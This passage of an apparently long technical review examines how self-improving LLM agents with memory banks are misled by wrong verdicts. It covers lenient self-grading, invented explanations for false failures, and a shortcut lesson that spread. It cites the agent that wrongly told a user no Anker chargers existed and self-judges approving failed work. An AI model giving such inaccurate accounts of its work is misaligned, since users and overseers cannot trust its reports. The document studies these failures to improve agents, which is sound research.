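| Model and test set | No memory | Outcome only | Outcome and process |
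|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, seen | 68.6% | 78.8% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, unseen | 74.9% | 79.4% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, seen | 65.0% | 76.9% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, unseen | 70.4% | 82.3% | 86.3% |

Three of the four improvements from the process term are larger than 10 points. Zeng and colleagues' measurements on ALFWorld suggest that rebuilding a memory bank would typically change the score by about 5 points, so these three improvements are probably real. The record therefore contains useful information that even a perfect verdict leaves out.

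That doesn't mean this information can replace the verdict. Zhang and colleagues always included the true outcome and never tested the process term alone. In their formula, a success always has a loss below 1 and a failure a loss of at least 1, so a wrong verdict would outweigh anything the process term could add. The process term also can't detect mistakes that cause no errors. The agent that left the old dinner in the calendar made no invalid calls and repeated nothing, so its attempt would get a perfect process score if it was of ordinary length.

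### A correct verdict doesn't identify the cause

In one of Allard and colleagues' examples, the user asked the agent to order a craft kit, move a dinner, email the attendees about the change, and remove certain saved properties. The agent failed and was told so. In its analysis, it blamed the email step, where it had entered the attendees' names instead of their addresses and received an error. But it also noted in the same analysis that it had then looked up the addresses and sent the email successfully.

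The agent had already repaired the mistake, so that mistake probably didn't cause the failure. Something probably went wrong in one of the other three parts, possibly with the dinner, since this agent has previously left an original event in the calendar when rescheduling.

The guideline is still good advice whenever the agent has to send an email and has only the recipients' names. The agent should look up each name in the contacts, ask the user if the match is unclear, and check that each address has an "@" and a domain. If the tool still returns an error, the agent should correct only the recipients that caused it.

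The model could easily have written the same guideline after a verdict of "success", crediting the address lookup. The verdict hardly matters here because the lesson comes from the tool's error message. But the bank contains no lesson about whatever actually caused the failure.

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models correctly identify the cause of a failure, using 1,821 recorded attempts at six kinds of task, including text adventures, household chores and web shopping. Two AI models annotated the failures in each record, and a human expert settled disagreements about the important failures. The models under test then had to say whether anything had gone wrong, where, and why.

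| | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised whether there was a failure | 95% | 94% |
| Overlap between the steps it blamed and the right ones | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Chose the right type of mistake, given the right steps | 45% | 56% |

Both models got all three parts right for fewer than 30% of the records. Their high scores for recognising failures are weak evidence of skill, because Huang and colleagues selected records that contained failures, so a model that always answered "yes" would also have scored well. The low scores for diagnosis are more informative. If models usually misidentify the cause even when they know that an attempt failed, then a memory bank built from perfect verdicts already contains many wrong explanations, so wrong verdicts would spoil fewer good lessons.

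Huang and colleagues separately measured whether reflecting on a failure helped. They gave an agent a recorded failure to learn from, sometimes followed by unrelated records. They then placed the agent in another attempt, just before the point where the same kind of mistake had occurred, and checked whether it avoided the mistake.

Agents avoided repeating a mistake confined to a single step in 48.5% of cases when the model had diagnosed the original failure correctly, and in 37.3% when it had not. An agent running on Qwen3-32B without memory avoided about 34% of mistakes of all kinds. The two sets of cases aren't quite comparable, but a typical wrong diagnosis seems to have been about as useful as no memory.

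Agents did much worse when the model found the right steps but explained them wrongly. It found the right steps in 745 cases and also explained them correctly in 363 of these. The published rates imply that in the other 382, agents avoided the mistake only about 21% of the time. This is a correlation, and mistakes that are hard to explain may also be hard to avoid. But it suggests that a wrong explanation of the decisive step does more harm than a lesson about something incidental, such as the email addresses. A false success may well lead to the more harmful kind of lesson, one that praises the step that ruined the attempt.

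Better diagnosis also didn't reliably lead to better behaviour. GPT-4.1 diagnosed failures better than Qwen3-32B, but averaged over six memory methods, it avoided 29% of repeated mistakes in text adventures, while Qwen avoided 34%. On household tasks they were about level, at 22% and 21%. Lessons from real failures could even lower the score. When the lesson came from a different text adventure and the test followed immediately, every memory method scored below the agent without memory. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lessons being too specific to the game they came from.

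Zhang and colleagues found a related problem with true outcomes. When DeepSeek's retrieval ranked lessons partly by how much they had improved the success rate, the agent succeeded on 78.8% of seen tasks and 79.4% of unseen ones, compared with 84.8% and 83.1% when it ranked them by similarity alone. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek succeeds so often that outcomes give little information about which lessons helped. With Qwen, ranking partly by outcome worked slightly better than ranking by similarity alone.

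### Do agents follow their lessons?

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered agents' memories to see whether the agents would behave differently. They tested 13 models on nine benchmarks with four memory systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank. Some of these systems store both full successful trajectories and written lessons, while ReasoningBank provides only lessons.

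The researchers altered stored trajectories by deleting the content but keeping the heading, shuffling the steps, or substituting trajectories from unrelated tasks. They altered lessons by deleting the content, garbling parts of it, filling the space with symbols, or substituting irrelevant statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."

On interactive tasks, agents clearly depended on the trajectories. With Qwen3-235B, the ALFWorld success rate of G-Memory, a system for teams of agents, fell from 78.4% to 47.8% when unrelated trajectories replaced one set of its examples, but only to 77.6% when symbols replaced the lessons. ExpeL with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% on HotpotQA with its normal lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones. Larger models were no more sensitive to the lessons than smaller ones. On some factual questions, even altering the trajectories made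 little difference, probably because the models could answer from what they had learned in training.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how strongly each part of the prompt affected the output of Qwen3 models running ExpeL. The lessons had little influence in any layer, the stored trajectories had a moderate influence, and the current attempt dominated the later layers. A false success may therefore do more harm in a system that stores whole trajectories as examples than in one that stores only lessons.

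Removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered success on all four WebArena sites tested, but garbled lessons, irrelevant statements and symbols worked about as well as the real lessons. Taken at face value, this means that much of the gain came from having a lessons section in the prompt, whatever it contained. Perhaps ReasoningBank's instruction to discuss each lesson at every step is enough to make the agent work more carefully, though nobody has tested that. If so, it could also explain why ReasoningBank's results changed so little between 70% and 90% judgement accuracy.

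The experiment doesn't quite show that wrong lessons are harmless, because none of the alterations resembles the fluent, relevant but mistaken lesson that a wrong verdict produces. An agent can easily ignore a row of symbols or a remark about art and still follow bad advice about the website it is using. The garbling was also mild. In the printed example, it replaces or removes a few words and leaves most of the lesson readable. On a single WebArena site, the noise in a comparison is about five points, so altered lessons that work "about as well" could have lost half of the original gain.

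Hajimiri and colleagues counted 8 to 12 mentions of ReasoningBank's memories per task on average. Agents mentioned at least one memory in more than 95% of tasks with Gemini 3 Flash and more than 75% with GPT-5.4-mini. The paper concludes that the memories actively guide the agent, but the counts are weak evidence for this because the prompt requires the agent to discuss its memories. With a limit of ten steps per task, 8 to 12 mentions is about one per step, and an agent following the prompt would produce that many even if it rejected every lesson.

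Zhao and colleagues' failure analysis gives better evidence that agents follow lessons. They looked at tasks where ReasoningBank's agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. In one, the user wanted the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent typed the search term, saw a list of unrelated products, and told the user there were no Anker chargers in the results. It was following a lesson on how to handle searches that find nothing. Without lessons, it pressed Enter after typing and found several chargers.

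For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping site, the published percentages fit 31 such cases out of 187 tasks. The lessons distracted the agent from its goal in 14 cases, it relied on wrong assumptions about the site in 10, and it jumped to a conclusion in 7. Chance must explain some of these cases. When Hajimiri and colleagues ran ReasoningBank three times on these tasks with a newer Gemini model, 15% of the tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. At that rate, chance would turn about nine successes into failures between any two runs, far fewer than 31. Because lessons raised the overall success rate, they must have turned more failures into successes than successes into failures. So the lessons seem to have changed the outcome of many tasks, though these numbers don't separate the effect of their content from the effect of having them in the prompt.

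Some of these cases may also be misclassified. In another example, the user asked what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. With lessons, the agent followed advice not to open an order whose total was already visible, and its answer counted as a failure. Without lessons, it answered $365.42, which counted as a success. But that amount belongs to order 170, which another of the paper's examples dates to May 2023, so the answer looks wrong.

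### Do better judges improve more?

If verdicts matter, agents that judge their own actions well should learn more than those that judge them badly. *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in seven text-based games. With every move, the agent predicted how many points the move would earn. The game calculated the real points but didn't show them to the agent.

Each agent played 30 practice episodes under lenient rules. It carried forward either its full history, including the predicted points, or its own summary of that history. After every three practice episodes, it played three test episodes, which were usually stricter or harder. Seven models each played seven games with both kinds of memory, for a total of 98 runs and 116,117 moves.

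In five of the games, the agent was right about whether a move would earn points 82% to 88% of the time. That is partly because most moves earned nothing. It did much worse in two games:

- **Chess.** The agent has to predict the exact positions of several pieces on a large board. It was right on 49.6% of moves, and on 36.5% it expected points and got none. An answer can look complete while several pieces are in the wrong place.
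- **Trust Evolution.** The agent plays against opponents whose strategies it can't see. It was right on 66.5% of moves, and on 29.1% it expected points and got none.

Runs with more accurate self-judgement did not improve more. The correlation between accuracy and lasting improvement was −0.23, or −0.11 using ranks. The correlation between accuracy in one block of practice and the change in the next test score was −0.01. Shi and colleagues conclude that an agent must also turn accurate judgements into usable rules. In Plants vs. Zombies, for example, GPT-5.5 wrote itself sensible advice about early defence, but the advice was too general to help with particular positions, and the model's score fell from 38.7 to 32.3. They also cite an audit by Haiyue Zhang, in which model judges were no better than chance at identifying the steps that had determined the outcome of household tasks.

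A correlation of −0.23 is weak evidence by itself. If the 98 runs were independent, the 95% interval would run from −0.41 to −0.03, which would suggest a weak negative relationship. But they aren't independent, because accuracy depends heavily on the game and there are only seven games. With seven independent cases, the same correlation would have an interval from −0.84 to 0.63, which allows anything from a strong negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one.

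Differences between the games could also hide a real benefit. An agent that earns no points and expects none judges its moves perfectly, but it has no successes to learn from. The measure of improvement is also a problem because it divides by the starting score, so runs that start near zero can get very large values. That may be why the correlation is weaker when calculated from ranks. The comparison with the next test score avoids this problem, but each test had only three episodes, and the resulting noise would push any correlation towards zero.

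Experiments that vary the accuracy of the verdicts but use the same tasks and model are a better guide. In the MemGuard experiments, every increase in corrupted labels lowered the success rate. That would be hard to explain if agents ignored the content of their memories.

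## Do wrong verdicts average out or build up?

Wrong verdicts can build up when an agent reads its old attempts before each new one. If a failed attempt is judged a success, the agent may repeat the mistake, and the judge may approve the repeat as well. Asadolahi and colleagues modelled this loop and measured it in one agent. Their model predicts that the share of wrong memories rises and then levels off, but their measurements probably overstate how much of that share the loop causes.

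### How one wrong approval leads to more

Suppose the calendar agent leaves the old dinner in place, the judge approves the attempt, and the system stores it as a success. The next time the user asks to move an event, the agent retrieves that attempt and repeats the mistake. If the judge misses it again, the memory bank holds two examples of the mistake, and the agent is more likely to retrieve one on the next request.

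*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) says that an error "propagates" when it affects how the agent acts and "reproduces" when the agent writes that influence into a new memory. A wrong memory that only propagates keeps causing the agent to fail some tasks. One that reproduces also adds new wrong memories, which can do the same.

Asadolahi and colleagues write the influence of memory *i* as

influence(*i*) = π(*i*) · τ(*Q_i*)

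Here π(*i*) is the probability that the agent retrieves the memory, *Q_i* is its stored score, and τ is the weight the agent gives to a memory with that score. A wrong approval can raise either factor.

Scoring wrong memories as right raises π when retrieval favours high scores. Suppose a bank holds 100 equally relevant memories, 40 of them wrong, and the agent uses the earlier retrieval rule, with probability proportional to e^(*Q_i*/T) and T = 0.5. If wrong memories score 0 and right ones score 1, wrong memories make up 8% of what the agent retrieves. If the judge gives the wrong ones a 1 too, they make up 40%.

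A wrong approval raises τ when the agent can see the grade. Asadolahi and colleagues' database agent, for example, ignores grades when it retrieves past queries but sees the grades afterwards. If it gives three times as much weight to queries marked correct, wrongly approving a query triples that query's influence. Removing grades from the retrieval rule therefore doesn't break the loop. Hiding the grades from the agent may not break it either if the agent stores written lessons, because a lesson written after a wrong approval still describes the mistake as a good strategy.

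### A model of the memory bank

The model follows *p*, the share of trusted memories that are wrong. A trusted memory is one that the judge approved. Four other quantities determine how *p* changes:

- *e*₀ is the agent's error rate when none of its trusted memories are wrong.
- κ (kappa) is the coupling, which is how much the error rate rises as *p* goes from 0 to 1.
- *ℓ* is the judge's leniency.
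- *s* is the judge's sensitivity.

The agent's error rate is *e* = *e*₀ + κ*p*, up to a maximum of 1. Of its new attempts, the judge approves a share *eℓ* that failed and a share (1 − *e*)*s* that succeeded. The wrong share among newly approved memories is therefore

*eℓ* / (*eℓ* + (1 − *e*)*s*)

The bank moves towards this value, which changes the error rate, and so on.

Asadolahi and colleagues estimated these quantities on the 1,534 questions in the development set of BIRD, a database benchmark. The agent read four past queries before each question. It erred on 32% of questions when none of the four was a false success, and on 61% when all four were. A straight line fitted to all the questions gave κ = 0.38. With the leniency of 0.76 and sensitivity of 0.90 measured for the agent's own grading, the model produces the following numbers if each round replaces the whole bank:

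| Round | Error rate | Wrong share of approved memories | Error rate, leniency halved | Wrong share, leniency halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 28% | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | 43% | 39% | 38% | 21% |
| 3 | 47% | 43% | 40% | 22% |
| Settled | 49% | 45% | 40% | 22% |

The share of wrong memories settles near 45%, compared with 42% in the agent's actual memory bank. Without feedback it would have stayed at 28%, so feedback makes it 1.6 times as large. It stops growing because the agent still succeeds on about half of its tasks and the judge approves most of those successes. Near the level where the share settles, only about 38% of the effect of an extra batch of wrong memories remains after one round. With the other values unchanged, the bank would become entirely wrong only if κ reached 0.68, where an agent with only wrong memories fails every time.

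The last two columns show what the model predicts for a judge with half the leniency, 0.38. The wrong share settles near 22%, and the error rate falls from 49% to 40%. Nobody has run the agent with such a judge to test this prediction. If the judge were as likely to approve a failure as a success, the error rate would settle at about 52%. By this calculation, the agent's actual grading, with a J of 0.14, prevents fewer than three errors per 100 questions.

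### Why the match with the real bank proves little

The least reliable number in the model is *e*₀. The agent erred on 47.6% of the questions without any memory and on 46.0% with its self-graded memory. If its error rate with a clean bank were really 32%, perfect grading would turn a memory that barely helps into one that prevents a third of all errors. The questions with four good precedents were probably easier. Similar questions often concern the same database, and a confusing database will produce both bad precedents and new mistakes.

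Asadolahi and colleagues checked for this by fitting the line separately to simple, moderate and challenging questions, and the slope stayed between 0.32 and 0.40. But three difficulty levels can't capture everything that makes one database harder than another. The researchers also recalculated the slope using each question's eight most similar past queries, only four of which the agent had read, and it rose to 0.44. The unread queries can't have misled the agent, so part of the slope probably reflects difficulty.

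The match between 45% and 42% is also less impressive than it looks, because an error rate of 46% with this judge would produce the 42% whatever caused the errors. If the same judge had graded the agent without memory, which has no feedback loop, 43% of the approved queries would have been wrong. The version of the model without feedback gives only 28% because it starts from the doubtful 32%.

Changing the grades gives better evidence that the loop does harm. When Asadolahi and colleagues marked down stored queries that showed signs of being wrong, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, and the gain was distinguishable from zero in both runs. Trusted mistakes were therefore lowering the agent's accuracy. The loss could be larger than 2.9 points, since the method missed many of the wrong queries, but nothing measured so far supports the 17-point gap between the model's clean bank and its settled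 one. The test covered one benchmark, with two orderings of the same questions.

Experiments with other agents also show that wrong records cause errors directly. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested several ways of adding past attempts to a driving agent's memory and compared each with a version that stored the correct trajectory instead of the agent's own. The agent did worse with its own attempts under every method, and the gap appeared immediately. *StateWise* (2026) changed one memory record in each of 150 test cases and kept everything else fixed. The wrong record substantially reduced task completion and led to unsafe actions. Removing the record made the agent safer but did little to restore task completion, because the agent had also lost information it needed. Deleting suspect memories therefore has a drawback, at least when they contain facts rather than general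 advice.

### A shortcut that spread

A bad method can spread even when every verdict is right. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ReasoningBank with the benchmark's true outcomes instead of a judge's verdicts. On WebArena's map tasks, the website sometimes failed to load a route, and the agent fell back on the haversine formula, which gives the straight-line distance between two points on a sphere.

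In one task, the user wanted to know whether Duquesne University was within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh airport. The agent took the coordinates from the page's URL, calculated a distance of 21.7 km, and multiplied it by 1.3 to allow for roads. It estimated a drive of 20 to 40 minutes and answered "yes". The answer was correct, and the checker accepted it. The agent then stored a lesson recommending the calculation as a reliable fallback when the route doesn't load.

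An estimate that rough is good enough for a yes-or-no question with a wide margin, but not for a question about the exact distance or driving time. The lesson didn't include this limit, and agents kept retrieving it and using the formula on later map tasks. The earlier the lesson entered the bank, the more often they used it. Whether it entered at all seemed to depend on chance, so two runs of the same agent could end up behaving quite differently.

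Because the attempt did succeed, a more accurate judge of outcomes would not have prevented this, but one that also assessed the method might have.

Ye and colleagues also found the opposite error. In another task, the user asked how much they had spent at a shop on a certain day. The agent found no orders and answered "$0.00", which was correct, but the checker marked it wrong because the expected answer was "0". The agent then explained its supposed failure with a lesson about checking other accounts, guest purchases and third-party marketplaces.

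### Explanations for failures that never happened

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) produced errors like this on purpose in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*. They tested three learning methods, including ACE, with two models on six benchmarks. In one condition, the records and results were all genuine, but some results arrived late and the system attached them to the wrong attempts, as can happen when a deployed agent processes many tasks at once.

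In the published averages, the agents scored 66.3% without learned lessons, 71.1% after learning with correctly matched results, and 68.0% after learning with mismatched ones, so they kept about 36% of the gain. The researchers counted the mismatches for two of the methods on the spreadsheet benchmark, and found that only 21% and 15% of attempts had the wrong result attached. Some of those results were still correct by chance, because the attempt they came from had the same outcome as the attempt they were attached to. The loss is large for so few wrong verdicts, though it is similar to that of the plain filter in the MemGuard experiments, which kept 45% of its gain when 20% of its labels were wrong.

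A wrong verdict can become a rule when an agent reflects on it. In one spreadsheet task, the agent succeeded but the system gave it the result of another attempt, which had failed. In its reflection, the agent invented a cause for the failure, and the method used this cause to justify two rule changes. Over the whole run, 16 real successes appeared as failures, and the agents consistently explained them as failures in their reflections.

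In another run, 6 of the 50 reflections in a round used mismatched results. The system tested the rules from that round on separate tasks, accepted them, and never replaced them. The agent cited one of these rules on all 50 test tasks. The stated reason for that rule was a general claim about what most of the round's failures had in common. The false failures were therefore part of the evidence for it, but Yu and colleagues can't trace the rule to any particular one.

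More learning didn't remove the damage in the one setting where this was tested, ACE on spreadsheets with a different kind of noise. Over three passes through the same training tasks, the score rose from 85.00% to 90.00% with clean data and fell from 76.25% to 73.75% with noisy data. The test had 80 tasks, so the fall with noisy data was only about two tasks and may not reflect a real decline. But if the errors had averaged out, the gap between the two scores should have narrowed, and it grew from 8.75 to 16.25 points.

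### The agent that kept looking for a tomato

False explanations can also persist when an agent retries a single task after a correct verdict of failure. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old logs of Reflexion agents running on GPT-3.5 in ALFWorld's simulated households. Of the 134 tasks, 50 required at least one reflection. In 16 of those 50, at least half of the later reflections were near copies of earlier ones.

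Those 16 tasks produced 121 reflections, and none mentioned the object its task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The environment restated the real task at the start of every attempt, but the agent kept following its reflections.

Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and erased the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first try, compared with seven and eight tries in the old logs. They take this as evidence that the reflections caused the failures. But the first attempts in the old logs also began with an empty memory, and they failed. Luck or a newer version of the model could explain the rerun's success. The repeated failures afterwards are still suspicious, because an agent that often solves a task without notes shouldn't fail six or seven more times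 with them.

Without memory, the agent solved none of the other 14 tasks in ten attempts. It's unclear whether the reflections had helped on those tasks, because Dixit and colleagues report that the 16 tasks took an average of 7.6 tries to solve in the old logs but count none of them as solved in their comparison.

Naming the wrong object seems to be a mistake specific to an older model. With GPT-4o-mini, all 142 reflections named the right object, although the agent again solved only two of the 16 tasks. Some of the reflections led the agent to make a new mistake, copying planning text from its notes into the commands it sent to the environment.

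### Why deleting the bad memory may not be enough

If an agent copies a wrong memory into new ones, deleting the original leaves the copies behind. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. The agent wrote new skills after each of five rounds, and it read all its existing skills both while working and while writing new ones. A checking program supplied the true outcomes.

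| Round | Skills | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Three handwritten skills only | 3 | 46% |
| 1 | 35 | 48% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% |

After the fifth round, Shang and colleagues deleted eight skills they had identified as harmful, which recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since the peak. Deleting these eight and every skill descended from them recovered 6.7 points. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a file had led to two others, for merging and rebasing code. Both remained after the original was deleted, and the agent kept failing four of the seven related test tasks.

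Tracing a skill's descendants requires a log of which skills the agent was reading when it wrote each new one. Shang and colleagues say that existing skill libraries don't keep such a log, and conclude that a system has to check skills before it admits them.

Their experiment is too small to establish that conclusion. The 95% interval around each score is about 30 points wide, and the whole decline is about six tasks. An agent that reads 179 skills might also do worse simply because its instructions are long, in which case deleting descendants could help by shortening them. On a second benchmark, where each task needs only one command, the same 179 skills raised success from 57.5% to 65.5%. So either the library was not badly contaminated or, as Shang and colleagues suggest, the contamination matters mainly on long tasks.

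Repeated rewriting can damage a memory bank even if everything that goes into it is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had it write lessons from its correct solutions. When it wrote the lessons in one pass over all the puzzles, it still solved every one. When it revised them after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6% by the tenth round. Each revision lost some details and added some false rules, and the next revision started from the result. A system like ReasoningBank, which adds lessons without rewriting old ones, avoids this problem but keeps every wrong lesson it stores.

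Deletion can also remove something useful. Yu and colleagues describe a spreadsheet rule that combined sensible advice with a warning the agent had picked up from misleading material. The agent cited the rule on 75 of 80 test tasks and solved 56 of those. ACE can only keep or delete a whole rule, so it could not remove the warning and keep the advice.

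## How can verdicts be made more reliable without an answer key?

A memory bank is hard to clean up after the fact, so it is better to catch a wrong verdict before the agent relies on it. In the most direct test, using a stronger judge helped little. New evidence, such as a search result or an error message, helped much more. An agent can also compare several attempts at one task, or reread the record a lesson came from before following it, though much of the evidence for these two methods comes from experiments that used true outcomes.

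### Why a second opinion may add nothing

The invented judge approves 90% of successes and 50% of failures, which gives a J of 0.40. Requiring approval from a second judge with the same rates raises J to 0.56 if the two judges' errors are independent, because both then approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of successes and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of failures. If the second judge makes exactly the same errors as the first, J stays at 0.40.

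Judges that read the same trajectory often make the same errors. Suppose an agent moves a dinner to a new time but leaves the old event on the calendar. Two models that read the agent's trajectory will probably both miss the old event, but searching the calendar for events with the same title would find it.

Asadolahi and colleagues express this as two requirements. For each memory, let *r* be the agent's own grade, V the score from a second check, and U the true outcome. The agent's error is *b* = *r* − U and the check's error is ν = V − U. The first requirement is that V correlates strongly with U. The second is that ν correlates only weakly with *b*, so that the check doesn't repeat the agent's errors.

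Several checks were tested on the bank of 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had given and graded itself. Each check could lower a memory's stored score but not change the answer. The last column shows how much each check raised the correlation between the stored scores and whether the answers were correct, which started at 0.22.

| Second check | Correlation with the truth | Correlation with the agent's errors | Gain |
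|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again several times | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| Haiku, as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

With the true answers, the gain would have been 0.75. The panel did no better than its best member because its members tended to be wrong together. The errors of the two larger GPT models had a correlation of 0.69, and when all three models agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. (Lowering every score by the same rule can't help either, since a right and a wrong memory with the same score would still have the same score afterwards.)

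The check against retrieved evidence lowered the scores of 123 of the 144 memories that Haiku had trusted. None of the 123 was correct, so the share of correct answers among the trusted memories rose from 10% to 71%. Choosing 123 memories at random would have lowered the scores of about 13 of the 15 correct ones.

This bank was an unusually hard test for judges without access to sources. The published figures imply that only about 16 of the 300 answers were right, and a model can hardly grade an obscure fact that it doesn't know. Stronger judges did much better in the tests by Sun and colleagues, where they had trajectories to examine, so the result from one agent's answers on 300 facts doesn't show that judges are useless for agents.

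It also can't separate the two requirements. The gains follow the correlations with the truth closely, and no check combined good truth-tracking with shared errors. Asadolahi and colleagues instead prove mathematically that shared errors matter. They split the check's error into a part that repeats the agent's and an unrelated part, ν = β*b* + η. Moving each stored score a fraction α of the way towards V changes the variance of its error from Var(*b*) to

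(1 − α(1 − β))² · Var(*b*) + α² · Var(η)

If β is 1 or more, every such correction makes the scores worse. Below 1, a small enough correction always helps, and the best choice of α removes this share of the variance:

(1 − β)² / ((1 − β)² + Var(η)/Var(*b*))

This is about a third for a check whose errors vary as much as the agent's and have a correlation of 0.31 with them. With no correlation, it would be a half. A check that shares some of the agent's errors is therefore less useful, but it still helps.

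### Warning signs that need no answer

Asadolahi and colleagues call their method for marking down their database agent's suspect queries LUCID. It flags a query in three cases:

- The query causes an error, takes more than 30 seconds, or gives different results when run twice.
- The result is empty or has only missing values, although the question expects an answer.
- The query filters on a name or similar text that isn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another memory.

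LUCID regrades a flagged query from "correct" to "wrong" but keeps it in the bank, where the agent can still read it as an example of what not to do. LUCID makes no extra model calls.

This raised accuracy on BIRD from 54.0% to 56.9%. The agent was 52.4% accurate without memory, so the benefit of memory nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percentage points. LUCID's advantage over self-grading was 1.9 points with one ordering of the questions and 3.9 with the other. Nobody tested a memory with flags and no self-grades, so it is unclear how much the self-grades still contributed.

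Acting on a flag is worthwhile only if flagged memories are wrong often enough. Let ρ be the flag's precision, the share of flagged memories that really are wrong. Let *g* be the average benefit of marking down a wrong memory and *h* the average cost of marking down a good one. The expected effect of a flag is

ρ*g* − (1 − ρ)*h*

This is positive when ρ > *h*/(*g* + *h*).

Suppose that marking down a wrong memory prevents 0.2 later failures on average, while marking down a good one causes 0.3. Flagging memories to mark down then reduces failures only if its precision, the share of flagged memories that are actually wrong, is above 0.3/0.5 = 60%. With a precision of 90%, 100 flags prevent 18 failures and cause 3. If the system picked memories at random from a bank in which 46% are wrong, 100 flags would prevent about 9 failures and cause about 16.

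On BIRD, 90% of the 649 flagged queries were wrong, compared with about 46% of all queries. At that precision, LUCID is a net benefit unless the harm from a mistaken flag (*h*) is more than nine times the gain from a correct one (*g*). Asadolahi and colleagues compare the 90% with a break-even point of 50%, which assumes that *g* and *h* are equal, but they didn't measure either.

The flags miss most wrong queries. For example, a query that joins the wrong tables but returns a plausible number triggers none of them. If the three banks behind the 649 flags each held all 1,534 queries, the flags caught a little over a quarter of the wrong ones. The missed queries keep the grades they already had, so missing them adds no new errors.

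Other agents can look for similar signs of failure. Asadolahi and colleagues suggest checking whether code compiles, whether a cited source exists and supports the claim, and whether repeating a tool call gives the same result. A calendar agent could count the events with the same title after moving one. Passing such checks is only weak evidence of success.

### Comparing several attempts at one task

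A single trajectory rarely shows which step decided the outcome. Comparing several attempts at the same task can help. In the parallel version of ReasoningBank, the agent makes five attempts with the same retrieved lessons. The model then reads all five trajectories together, looks for strategies that led to success and mistakes that led to failure, and writes up to five lessons. No separate judge labels the attempts, so the model must infer which ones succeeded. It also picks the best attempt without an answer key.

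Ouyang and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping tasks:

| Memory and attempts | How the attempt was scored | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, five attempts | Model's choice | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank, one attempt | The only attempt | 49.7% |
| Five attempts, separate lessons from each | Model's choice | 52.4% |
| Five attempts, lessons from comparing them | Model's choice | 55.1% |
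| Five attempts, lessons from comparing them | Random choice | 53.0% |
| Five attempts, lessons from comparing them | Success if any attempt succeeded | 62.1% |

The model saw five of its attempts side by side, but its choices scored only 2.1 points higher than a random choice. Perfect choices would have scored 9.1 points higher, so the model was poor at recognising its own successes.

Comparing the attempts added 2.7 points over writing separate lessons, but that is a difference of only five tasks, well within the noise. The evidence that five attempts produce better lessons than one is stronger. With lessons from five attempts, even a randomly chosen attempt did better on all five groups of WebArena tasks with all three models, and overall gains were 2.4 to 3.0 points. But these gains may come partly from having five times as much material.

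*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from comparison. The agent makes eight attempts at each task. A judge diagnoses each attempt, and the model writes a reflection on every one that failed or succeeded for the wrong reasons. The model then compares the attempts and writes one lesson. With GPT-5.6 Sol on WebArena, the agent succeeded 64.2% of the time without memory, 61.3% with a separate summary of each attempt, and 70.1% with lessons from comparison. The full system, which also replaces outdated lessons, reached 72.9%.

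Hippo's judge had an answer key on WebArena. It saw the reference answer and the official result, and its job was to explain failures and detect lucky successes. The model that wrote the lessons didn't receive the reference answer directly, but it read the judge's explanations, which could reveal parts of the answer.

In one task, the user asked how much they had spent on food-related shopping in March 2023, and the agent failed in all eight attempts. The judge explained that the total should have included a cake topper and a share of the shipping costs. The resulting lesson helped the agent answer a later question about home decoration correctly in all eight attempts, compared with none without memory. Without the answer key, a judge would have had little reason to object to the original total. The 8.8-point advantage on WebArena therefore shows the value of comparison when the true outcomes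 are known.

On SWE-Bench-Verified, Hippo's judge had only the bug report, the trajectory and the proposed patch. GPT-5.6 Sol still improved from 81.5% without memory to 88.5%, and three weaker models gained between 7.4 and 8.1 points. These gains are several times larger than the variation between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 83.8% when it used reflections on single attempts directly, so comparing attempts and maintaining the memory bank together added 4.7 points. Song and colleagues didn't test these two steps separately on this benchmark. Coding is also a favourable case, because an agent can run the program while it works.

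Comparing attempts at the same task helps most when some succeed and others fail. On WebArena, tasks gained 3.3 points from lessons based on eight attempts when all eight had failed, 13.0 when most had failed, 23.0 when most had succeeded, and 55.8 when the attempts were evenly split, though this last group had only 24 tasks. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, such as leaving the old dinner in the calendar, comparing the attempts won't reveal it.

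The method also needs an environment that the agent can reset or copy. Song and colleagues ran simultaneous attempts on separate copies of the websites, which isn't possible with a user's real inbox.

### Checking a lesson against its source

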